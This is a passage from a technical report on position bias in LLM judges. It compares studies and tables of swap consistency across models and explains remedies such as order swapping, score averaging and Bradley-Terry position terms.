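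When two answers were identical, the 2023 judges always called a tie, even Claude-v1, which was very unstable on answers that were merely similar. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also used pairs of identical answers to test five judges, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It called position bias negligible because the measured bias never exceeded 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Claude-v1 would presumably have passed that test too, so the result can't show that newer judges have improved.

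### Order or chance?

Language models can reply differently to the same prompt, so a judge's verdicts would sometimes conflict even if the answers stayed in the same order. In *Judging the Judges*, a different study with the same title, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) set out to separate this variation from the effect of swapping the answers. They tested 15 judges on MT-bench and DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, using answers from about 40 models, for a total of more than 150,000 evaluations.

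They use three metrics. Repetition stability comes from sending the same prompt several times. For each prompt, it takes the share of replies that give the most common verdict, and then averages over all prompts:

repetition stability = (1/*N*) × Σ (count of the most common verdict / number of repeats)

Position consistency is what this report calls swap consistency. Preference fairness measures the direction of the bias. Its formula multiplies the number of conflicts that favour the second answer by their share of all conflicts, subtracts the same product for the first answer, and rescales the result to run from −1 to +1:

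raw score = *S* × *S*/(*S* + *F*) − *F* × *F*/(*S* + *F*)

The formula's numerator, *S*² − *F*², equals (*S* − *F*)(*S* + *F*), so the raw score simplifies to *S* − *F*. Dividing this by the number of pairs gives the direction measure defined above.

An earlier version of the study, *Juding the Judges* (2024) (the misspelling is in the title), covers about 100,000 evaluations and gives these results on MT-bench:

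| Judge | Repetition stability | Swap consistency | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.70 | +0.06 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | +0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 |

Chance explains only a small part of the conflicting verdicts. With a repetition stability of 0.97, GPT-4 would give different verdicts on two identical prompts about 6% of the time. Its verdicts differed 18% of the time when the answers were swapped. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when a prompt was repeated, but changed it 24% of the time when the answers were swapped.

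GPT-4's swap consistency is also much higher in Shi and colleagues' study than the 65.0% that Zheng and colleagues measured, probably mostly because of the choice of answers. Shi and colleagues compared 30 models of very different quality with Vicuna-13B, so many of the pairs were easy to judge, while Zheng and colleagues used two answers from one model.

They looked into this directly and found that consistency rises with the gap in quality between the two models. Part of this relationship is built into the way they measure the gap. They start from a win rate,

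win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × (consistent ties + conflicts)) / *n*

and take its distance from 0.5 as the quality gap. Every conflict counts as half a win for each side, which pulls the win rate towards 0.5. If a judge conflicts on 40% of the pairs, no model can have a win rate above 0.8, however good it is, so the gap can't exceed 0.3. The comparison with LLaMA-13B doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

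The length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt had little effect on position bias, even though one might expect a judge to lose track of the first answer after reading a long second one.

### The favoured position isn't always the first

Position bias can favour either the first or the second answer. In the MT-bench test of 2023, all three judges favoured the first, but most of the judges in Shi and colleagues' table favoured the second. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for the second answer was extreme on DevBench, with a direction score of +0.75 and a swap consistency of 0.23.

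The direction of position bias can vary even for a single model. ChatGPT strongly favoured the second answer in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, favoured the first in Zheng and colleagues' test a few weeks later. The two experiments used different templates, but this can't fully explain the reversal, because GPT-3.5 still favoured the first answer when Zheng and colleagues asked it for two scores, as the Vicuna template does. The answers also differed, and the model version may have too.

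Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured the second answer on coding questions, even though its average direction of +0.02 shows almost no overall preference. GPT-4o favoured the first answer on coding questions. Opposite leanings on different kinds of question can cancel out in an average, so the overall figure would mislead a team that uses GPT-4 only to compare code.

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 and a later version of GPT-4 pick the winners of written debates from the website debate.org. Both did fairly well, with GPT-4 agreeing with the audience's vote on up to 86% of 1,500 debates. Both also favoured the second position, which here means the side listed second when the prompt named the possible winners. The study swapped the order of that list but kept the speeches in their original order.

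Liu and colleagues tested the order of the speeches separately, on a set of debates in which each side spoke last equally often and won equally often. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the side in favour of the motion as the winner in 389 of 642 debates when that side spoke last, but in only 215 of 642 when the opposing side did. The last speaker had no real advantage in this set, so the difference comes from GPT-3.5's bias towards whoever spoke last.

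Newer judges differ from one another just as much. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three of them compare summaries in both orders. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 order-dependent verdicts, 794 favoured the second summary, one favoured the first, and the rest followed no clear pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts, divided 68 to 38. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary by 273 to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it preferred the first of two answers on 21 of 29 questions.

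Position can matter even when the judge sees a single answer, because the prompt may list descriptions of what each score from 1 to 5 means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotated these descriptions and found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B chose the first one too often, while Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last one too often. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. Each judge's bias was the same on every dataset. Results for pairs of answers are less consistent, so it is safer to measure the direction of a judge's bias on the task at hand.

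### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Small models are still very sensitive to order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs. Llama3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap commercial model, on 25.3%.

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest test on chatbot answers, using 2,391 pairs from MT-bench. They measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts, over both orders, that go to the first answer. Without ties, this is half the size of the direction measure, so its maximum is 0.5.

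| Judge | Released | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 |

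A buyer can't assume that the newest model has the least position bias. Norman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and frontier models have systematically less of it, and the best results do come from large models. But GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 have the third- and fourth-highest bias of all 21 judges, and GPT-5.4 does worse than GPT-4o, which is almost two years older.

A low value in this table doesn't rule out conflicts either, because conflicts in opposite directions cancel out. Norman and colleagues therefore counted changed verdicts for 16 of the judges. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of the MT-bench pairs. On JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct, the median was 17%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%.

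Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, at 0.58 times their MT-bench rates. They were also the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench. Choosing between two answers is easier for a judge that can work out which is correct, but two decent chatbot answers on MT-bench are hard for any judge to separate.

The results for two more recent judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, come from a different task. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes research proposals and compared it with three others on 100 topics in language technology. Four systems make six pairs per topic, so each judge compared 600 pairs in both orders and named a winner or a tie on each of five criteria. The prompt warned against position bias. The table gives swap consistency as ranges because Ma and colleagues ran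 the comparison with two versions of their system.

| Criterion | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 89.0–89.5% | 87.2–88.2% |
| Significance | 83.2–85.0% | 72.3–73.3% |
| Feasibility | 91.7–92.2% | 80.3–82.3% |
| Clarity | 91.2–92.0% | 74.2–76.0% |
| Expected effectiveness | 90.5–90.7% | 86.0–87.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was steadier than Claude Opus 4.8 on every criterion. On significance, GPT-5.6 Sol still changed about one verdict in six when the order of answers changed, while Claude Opus 4.8 changed more than one in four. Significance is hard to judge from a proposal alone, and the two judges also disagreed with each other on it unusually often.

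These percentages include many easy pairs. On novelty, for example, both judges preferred the new system to a rival, Chain of Ideas, almost every time. The judges were probably less consistent on close pairs. Some verdicts may also have changed at random rather than because of the order. Ma and colleagues don't report how often verdicts changed when the order stayed the same.

The figures from 2023 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4's 65% comes from pairs chosen to be nearly equal, while the newer judges were tested on a mixture. The best judges have probably become less sensitive to order, but by how much is unclear. Even a few per cent of changed verdicts can matter when two chatbots are nearly level on a leaderboard, so many evaluations now judge every pair in both orders.

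### Why would position matter at all?

Zheng and colleagues suspected two causes of position bias, the left-to-right design of language models and their training data, and left both to later work. The judge may also be favoring an answer's label, such as "A", rather than its position.

The label is the easiest to test because researchers can change it without moving the answers. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, GPT-4's results hardly changed, and it favoured the first answer on 28.7% of questions, compared with 30.0% before. Claude-v1's swap consistency rose from 23.8% to 56.2% and its bias shifted to the second answer, so much of its apparent position bias was a bias toward the name "Assistant A".

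In the debate study, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the label B over A, and −1 over 1. When the side against the motion was labelled −1, GPT-3.5 named it the winner in 409 of 647 debates, even when the other side had the last word. After Liu and colleagues shuffled both labels and positions, GPT-3.5 still tended to pick the side in favour of the motion.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the effect of labels from the effect of order in a different task, where models pick from lists of up to 160 options. Most models picked too often from the beginning of the list. When the researchers reversed the numbering so that the list started with the highest number, the models still picked mostly from the beginning. Labels matter for some models, but they don't explain the whole effect.

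The left-to-right explanation starts from the causal mask, which lets each token in these models use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Even if two answers are equally good, the model processes the first without any information from the second, then processes the second using information from the first.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses position bias mathematically. A model processes text in many layers. In each layer, later tokens draw on earlier tokens, which already carry information from the text before them. Over many layers, this gives the beginning of the prompt extra weight. The signals that encode the distance between tokens tend to favour the most recent text instead, because they weaken connections to distant text. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) adds a third influence, the attention sink, which is a tendency to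 give a lot of weight to the first few tokens regardless of their meaning.

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) tested part of this. Models searching for one item in a long prompt gave it more weight when it was near the beginning or end than in the middle. When the researchers altered the causal mask in the earlier layers, the weights in the later layers changed. So the mask influences which positions a model attends to, at least when it searches a long text, but this may not hold when it compares two answers of a few paragraphs each.

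The theory's main weakness as an explanation of judges' behaviour is that it fits too many outcomes. One force favours the beginning and another favours the end, so the theory is compatible with a judge that leans either way. To explain a particular model's bias, it would need to predict which force is stronger in that model.

Differences between related models suggest that training affects position bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost none and Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lot, although both read from left to right. This is only a hint, because the two models also differ in size and design details. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same comparisons, with the preferred answer usually first for one copy and first half the time for the other.

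Position bias also seems to depend on how much the model reasons before answering. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions from A to D and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions. For Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the difference was 12.1 points when it answered immediately and 2.7 when the prompt told it to think step by step. For GPT-5.2, it was 3.6 points either way. Models with a built-in thinking mode showed almost no position bias.

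Reasoning may help less with choosing between two good travel posts than with multiple-choice questions, which have a correct answer that reasoning can find. We can't tell from Norman and colleagues' results, because they switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and five other models to keep the comparison even. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 might have done better with it on.

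## Correcting for answer order

Telling the judge to ignore answer order, the simplest remedy for position bias, did not eliminate it in GPT-4. The model already had that instruction when Wang and colleagues found that its verdicts on 37 of 80 questions conflicted between the two orders. A judge may be unable to follow the instruction because it sees only one order at a time and can't compare its verdict with the one it would give for the other.

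Instructions can reduce a judge's bias toward a visible feature of the text, but they may also make the judge less able to tell better answers from worse ones. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favour answers with citations. When the vaguer of two similar answers cited sources, GPT-5.5 picked it 50.5% of the time. Strict instructions to ignore citations reduced this to zero. In another set of pairs, the answer with citations left out a reasoning step, and both human annotators preferred the complete answer on 91 of 100 pairs. As the instructions became stricter, the judges began calling such pairs ties.

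Most remedies for position bias therefore change which prompts the judge receives, or how a program combines the verdicts. (Worked examples in the prompt can also make verdicts more consistent, at the price of longer prompts.)

| Remedy | Judgments per pair | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | There are enough pairs for the bias to even out |
| Both orders, conflicts count as ties | 2 | A conflict means the answers are about equally good |
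| Both orders, average the scores | 2 | Coming first adds about the same to either answer's score |
| Several explanations in each order | 6, with three per order | The judge's mistakes differ between explanations |
| People judge the unstable pairs | 6, plus the human work | The verdicts vary most on pairs the judge gets wrong |
| Position term in a statistical model | 1 or 2 | Order shifts the odds by the same factor on every pair |

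### Random order and swapping

A program can randomly choose which answer comes first in each pair. Each verdict is still biased, but each chatbot comes first about half the time, so neither has an advantage in the long run. Zheng and colleagues call this the more aggressive approach and say it can work at a large scale.

Random order is the natural choice for list ranking, since five answers have 120 possible orders. The judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked five answers at a time, shown in a new random order for each prompt. These judges had little position bias to correct. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% for a neutral judge.

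Zheng and colleagues used a more conservative rule in their own experiments. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and declared an answer the winner only if it won both times. Any conflict counted as a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applied the same rule to the verdicts of GPT-5.1.

The drawback is that a tie can now mean either that the answers are equally good or that one is better and the judge can't reliably tell which. Soumik tested the rule on MT-bench and on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human label.

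| Judge | MT-bench, one order | MT-bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping the answer order helped a little on MT-bench, where people also declare ties, so a tie can be the right verdict. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On LLMBar, every judge did worse. A tie is never right there, so every conflict counted as a mistake, even when one of the two verdicts was correct. Much of the loss therefore comes from the scoring rule. If a tie had earned half a point, a judge that reversed its choice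 when the order changed would have scored the same as the average of its two orders.

Better prompts can reduce conflicts. When Soumik combined swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a rubric, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose to 69.5%. But the same combination cut Llama 3.3 70B's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%.

### A worked example

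Suppose a judge compares chatbots X and Y on many questions. It picks X 80% of the time when X's answer comes first and 40% when it comes second, and it never declares a tie. If the two verdicts on each question are independent, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | X wins when second (40%) | Y wins when X is second (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| **X wins when first (80%)** | 32%: X wins both | 48%: conflict |
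| **Y wins when X is first (20%)** | 8%: conflict | 12%: Y wins both |

X wins in both orders 32% of the time, loses in both 12% of the time, and gets conflicting verdicts the other 56%. If each conflict counts as half a win, X's win rate is 32% + 28% = 60%. Random order gives the same result on average, because the mean of X's win rates in the two orders is (80% + 40%)/2 = 60%. Judging both orders instead of one random order changes the noise and the number of ties, but not the expected win rate.

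In practice, the two verdicts on a question aren't independent, because an answer that wins in the harder position will usually win in the easier one too. If that always happened, X would win both orders 40% of the time and lose both 20% of the time. Conflicts would fall to 40%, and the win rate would stay at 60%.

The rule for handling conflicts matters much more. With independent verdicts, X's win rate is 32% if only double wins count, 60% if conflicts count as half a win, and 73% if the developer discards them, because 32/(32 + 12) = 0.73. A win rate from swapped comparisons means little without a statement of which rule was used.

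Judging each question in both orders reduces noise only modestly for the number of prompts it takes. With 100 questions in random order, the win rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Judging the same questions in both orders takes 200 prompts and reduces the error to 3.2 points. Using those 200 prompts on 200 different questions in random order would give 3.5 points. These figures assume that every question has the same 80% and 40% chances. If questions differ a lot, the extra prompts are better used on new questions.

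A statistical model can try to remove the bias instead of averaging over it. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For X these are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 when first and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 when second. The model splits them into a quality term, which stays the same, and a position term, which changes sign:

quality + position = 1.39

quality − position = −0.41

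The solution is a quality term of 0.49 and a position term of 0.90. Setting the position term to zero and converting back gives a corrected preference of 1/(1 + e^−0.49), or 62%.

The correction adds only two points here, but it grows with the bias. If the quality term were still 0.49 and the position term were 3, the judge would pick X 97% of the time when X came first and 8% when it came second. The average of the two orders would be 52%, which makes X and Y look almost equal, while the corrected preference would still be 62%. That figure depends on order shifting the log-odds equally on every question. It is also only an estimate of what this judge would prefer without position bias, which may differ from what people prefer.

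### Averaging scores and sampling explanations

When a judge gives each answer a score, a program can average each answer's scores over both orders. Suppose X gets 9 and Y gets 7 when X comes first, while Y gets 8 and X gets 7 when Y comes first. The two verdicts conflict, so the result is a tie under the conservative rule. With averaging, X wins narrowly, by 8 to 7.5. Averaging takes the size of each lead into account, which helps only if larger leads reflect larger differences in quality.

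A judge's probabilities can be averaged in the same way. If a judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and 45% when it comes second, picking the likelier winner each time produces conflicting verdicts, while averaging the probabilities gives X 67.5%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average of a judge's probabilities with its most likely verdict. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The gain was small for GPT-4o and large for weak judges. When the judges compared pairs without writing an explanation, GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 89.7% to 90.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 58.9% to 68.6%.

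They also found that writing an explanation can make a judge less accurate. Once a judge has argued for one answer, it puts nearly all its probability on that answer, even if the probabilities were more evenly split before. When judges gave scores and a program averaged the probabilities, accuracy was higher without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But each judge wrote only one explanation per prompt, so its probabilities depended on whichever argument it happened to write.

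Wang and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2023 by sampling several explanations. With random variation switched on, the judge wrote three explanations for each order, each followed by scores for both answers. Each answer's final score was the average of its six scores. In general, with *k* explanations per order,

final score = (sum of *k* scores when first + sum of *k* scores when second) / 2*k*

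To test this, three of the authors independently marked Vicuna's answer as a win, tie or loss against ChatGPT's on all 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark. Their majority opinion served as the answer key. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched it and the cost of judging all 80 questions. The results for one order are averages over 100 random assignments of the answers' positions.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT cost |
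|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before explanation | 52.7% | $2.00 | 44.4% | $0.10 |
| One explanation before scores | 56.5% | $2.00 | 52.6% | $0.10 |
| Three explanations, one order | 58.7% | $3.19 | 53.2% | $0.17 |
| Six explanations, one order | 60.9% | $6.38 | 55.6% | $0.34 |
| Three explanations in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 | 58.7% | $0.34 |
| The same, with people judging 20% | 73.8% | $23.10 | 71.3% | $18.30 |

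The average annotator matched the answer key 71.7% of the time, at an estimated cost of $30.

Correcting for order accounts for only a small part of GPT-4's rise from 52.7% to 62.5%. The fairest comparison is between six explanations in one order and three in each order, which cost the same. The difference is 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4, or about one question, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT. Writing the explanation first and sampling several of them produced most of GPT-4's gain. Sampling also made ChatGPT much less sensitive to order, cutting its conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%. ChatGPT improved little with more than three explanations per prompt.

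### Sending unstable cases to people

The last row of the table adds human judgment where the judge seems least sure. Wang and colleagues measure this with an entropy score, which is zero when all the verdicts on a pair agree and rises as they spread out. Three explanations in each order give six verdicts. If *p* is the share of them that are wins, ties or losses for one answer, then

entropy = −(*p*(win) ln *p*(win) + *p*(tie) ln *p*(tie) + *p*(loss) ln *p*(loss))

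where an outcome that never occurs adds nothing. Some examples:

| Six verdicts on answer X | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 6 wins | 0 |
| 5 wins, 1 loss | 0.45 |
| 3 wins, 3 losses | 0.69 |
| 4 wins, 1 tie, 1 loss | 0.87 |
| 2 wins, 2 ties, 2 losses | 1.10 |

The entropy score is higher for four wins, a tie and a loss than for an even split between wins and losses, although the even split gives less indication of which answer is better. This happens because the formula treats the three outcomes as unrelated labels and doesn't account for a tie being between a win and a loss.

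People then judge the 20% of questions with the highest entropy (16 of the 80). With ChatGPT as the judge, this selection worked better than choosing questions at random. It also worked better than selecting by the entropy of six verdicts in a single order, so disagreement between orders is useful for choosing questions.

GPT-4's final accuracy of 73.8% is slightly above the average annotator's 71.7%, but it is probably inflated. The majority opinion of the three annotators seems to have supplied both the verdicts on the 16 questions and the answer key, which would make those verdicts correct automatically. Without them, GPT-4's 59 correct verdicts out of 80 would fall to 43 out of 64, or 67%. The annotators' accuracy is also too high, because each of them helped decide the majority. The costs cover different amounts of work, since the $23.10 pays for three people to judge 16 questions and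 the $30 pays for one person to judge all 80.

The same arithmetic suggests that the entropy score did find hard questions. GPT-4 had 50 correct verdicts before human review, and 43 of them were on the 64 questions that nobody reviewed, so it must have been right on only 7 of the 16 that people reviewed. But its verdicts on the other 21 unreviewed questions were still wrong. If a judge makes the same mistake six times, the entropy is zero and the question is never sent to a person.

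### Adding bias terms to a ranking model

With many chatbots, the two equations of the worked example become a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score and predicts verdicts from the difference between two scores. A position term fits in easily:

log-odds that the first answer wins = strength of first − strength of second + position term

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a model of this kind instead of average win rates, with extra terms for answer length and for a judge's bias toward particular models. Each judge also needs its own position term. *BayesJudge* estimated this term at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means the judge favours the second answer.

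A position term can still be useful when every pair has been judged in both orders. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the two orders removes the direction of the bias but makes differences in quality look smaller. If *D* is the judge's net preference for the first position when two answers are equally good (0 for a neutral judge, 1 for a judge that always picks the first), averaging multiplies the quality term by about 1 − *D*² when the answers are close in quality.

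The judge in the worked example would pick the first of two equal answers 71% of the time and the second 29%, so *D* is 0.42 and 1 − *D*² is 0.82. Multiplying by 0.82 reduces the quality term from 0.49 to 0.40, which is why averaging gave 60% instead of 62%. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, the quality term would fall to 36% of its original value.

Most real judges lose less than that. Among 15 judges that Liu and colleagues compared on one dataset, the median judge kept 93% of its sensitivity to quality after averaging, though Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. This loss doesn't by itself reverse the winner of any pair, but it does harm when a developer combines several judges and gives the less sensitive ones less weight, because a judge with a strong position bias can then seem unable to recognise quality.

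Adding position terms reduced log loss, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, by 14% to 23% when predicting the judges' verdicts on four datasets. On MT-bench, it also moved GPT-4 above Claude-v1 into first place, matching a ranking from 1,689 human votes. The evidence of better agreement with people is modest, because only those two of the six chatbots changed places and log loss for predicting human votes fell by only about 1.5%. A smaller improvement is expected for human votes, since the position terms describe the judge's bias.

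### When comparisons can't reveal a bias

Comparisons alone may contain no information about a length term, even though it looks as easy to add to the model as a position term. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* for any feature that stays fixed for each answer.

Suppose that, after correction for order, a judge prefers a long answer to a short one with log-odds of 1. The long answer may be better by 1 with no bonus for length, equally good with a bonus of 1, or worse by 1 with a bonus of 2. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. The problem remains with any number of answers, because adding some amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting the same amount from the length bonus leaves every prediction unchanged.

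Swapping the order of two answers changes their positions but not their lengths, so it can help correct for position bias but not for length bias.

More data can't help either. Xu and colleagues varied the length bonus in 48 sets of comparisons and let the quality scores adjust. The fit didn't change at all, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Software will still return a "debiased" ranking because such models include a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing any data. Here, the prior is that quality is unrelated to length, and the ranking follows from that assumption.

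Correcting for length can help when longer answers are no better. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which extra wording added no content, and measured what share of the true top five each method found. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the length correction raised that share from 50% to 82%. Judging both orders and taking the majority vote made no difference for the biased judges, because it doesn't remove the preference for length. But in a set of real summaries, where people tended to score longer ones higher, the length correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

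There are two ways to get the missing information:

- **Write each answer twice**, once tersely and once with padding. Both versions have the same content and therefore the same quality, so the judge's preference between them reveals the length bonus. This works only if the evaluator controls how the answers are written, and it adds comparisons.
- **Obtain some trusted labels**, from people or a strong judge, and use the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With 10 or more labels, this test never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 trials. The trials used only 60 independent sets, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Even with 40 labels, the test approved the correction in only 59% of the sets where length was misleading. Those labels cost about $0.14 from a strong judge, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole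 evaluation.

The proof doesn't rule out every length correction. A chatbot's answers vary in length from question to question, so the OSCAR model can estimate a length effect when it ranks chatbots. But longer answers may also be more complete, in which case the model counts some real quality as a length effect.

A judge's favouritism towards its own model family can also be impossible to separate from quality. If two judges from rival companies compare one chatbot from each company and rate them equally good, the chatbots may be equal, or one may be better while both judges are biased towards the other. A third judge, from a company with no chatbot in the comparison, can help distinguish these explanations.

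### Combining several judges with a few human labels

Even without position bias, a judge may favor different answers than people do. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by combining many cheap verdicts from several judges with a small number of human votes.

The method first gives each judge its own set of chatbot scores and its own position term. If the comparisons connect all the chatbots, showing one pair in both orders is enough to separate the scores from the position term. A loop of comparisons can also separate them without any swaps. For example, if a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, the differences in quality cancel, and the log-odds that the first answer wins sum to three times the position term. The separation fails if one baseline chatbot always comes first and the others are never compared with each other, because every comparison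 then includes both the baseline's quality and the bonus for coming first.

Next, DIAL uses the judges' scores to find a consensus list of scores, which each judge follows to a different degree. It also finds the main ways judges depart from that consensus.

The human votes then connect this consensus to people's preferences. The simplest version assumes that people's scores are the consensus scores multiplied by a single positive number. With 20 chatbots, the votes have to determine only that number instead of 19 differences in strength, so far fewer votes are needed. But multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores, so the final ranking is the judges' ranking, and extra human votes can't correct it.

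An adaptive version lets the human votes change the consensus itself. It chooses the scores that minimise

misfit to human votes + λ × misfit to judge verdicts

When λ is zero, only the human votes count. As λ grows, the result approaches the simple version. DIAL chooses λ by estimating how well each setting would predict a human vote left out of the calculation.

Cai and colleagues tested both versions with 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts, using questions from Chatbot Arena, MT-bench and a third benchmark, PandaLM. On the Arena data, both versions agreed well with a separate human ranking, even with few human votes. A ranking based on human votes alone needed about 800 votes to reliably give usable scores, because a chatbot that has won every comparison gets an infinite score. With only 2,000 judge verdicts, the simple version barely improved as human votes were added, while the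 adaptive version kept improving.

DIAL's advantage is smaller when human votes are plentiful. A simpler method ranks the chatbots from human votes, then adjusts their scores using the judges' consensus. It came within 0.013 of the adaptive version on a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. With 3,200 human votes, the simpler method did slightly better.

Like the worked example, DIAL assumes that a judge's position bias is the same on every pair. This assumption can be wrong, since GPT-4 shows little position bias on average but prefers the second answer on coding questions. DIAL also treats people as one group with shared preferences, and Cai and colleagues found subgroups for which its calibration failed.

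## What worked examples in the prompt change

A developer with a few human verdicts can also put them in the judge's prompt as demonstrations. Each demonstration contains a question, one or two answers, and the verdict, usually with an explanation. The new question and answers follow, and the judge gives its verdict in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from its prompt without any further training. A prompt with no demonstrations is "zero-shot".

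For the basil question, a worked example might contain the answers from chatbots A and B, a comment that B adds a useful warning about the fridge, and a verdict for B. The judge could learn the output format, which is a short comment followed by a letter. It could learn the balance of verdicts, and pick the second answer more often if the second answer wins in three examples. Or it could learn the standard of quality, such as that a warning about a common mistake is worth an extra sentence.

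Developers mostly want the examples to teach the judge the standard, but better agreement with people doesn't show that the examples did so. Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's answers. A judge that accepts 60% of them at random will agree with people 56% of the time. If the examples make it accept 80%, still at random, agreement rises to 68%. To separate the three effects, experiments have to change one property of the examples at a time.

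| What the examples might teach | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | Keep the layout but make the verdicts wrong | Most of the benefit remains |
| Balance of verdicts | Change the mix of verdicts while the judge scores the same new answers | The judge's own mix of verdicts changes too |
| Standard of quality | Use examples from people with a different standard | The judge ranks new answers more as those people do |

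Research on older language models mostly suggested that worked examples influence a model through their balance of verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) summarise three results in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. GPT-3 favoured the most common label in its examples, the mix of labels mattered more than whether they were correct, and reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

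### Three demonstrations on MT-bench

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt to see whether they would reduce position bias. They chose three good judgments: one favoring answer A, one favoring answer B and one tie. GPT-4 had written the judgments, which compared answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna to questions like those in MT-bench. With these examples in the prompt, they repeated their hardest position test, in which both answers come from GPT-3.5.

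| Judge | Demonstrations | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | three | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | three | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | none | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
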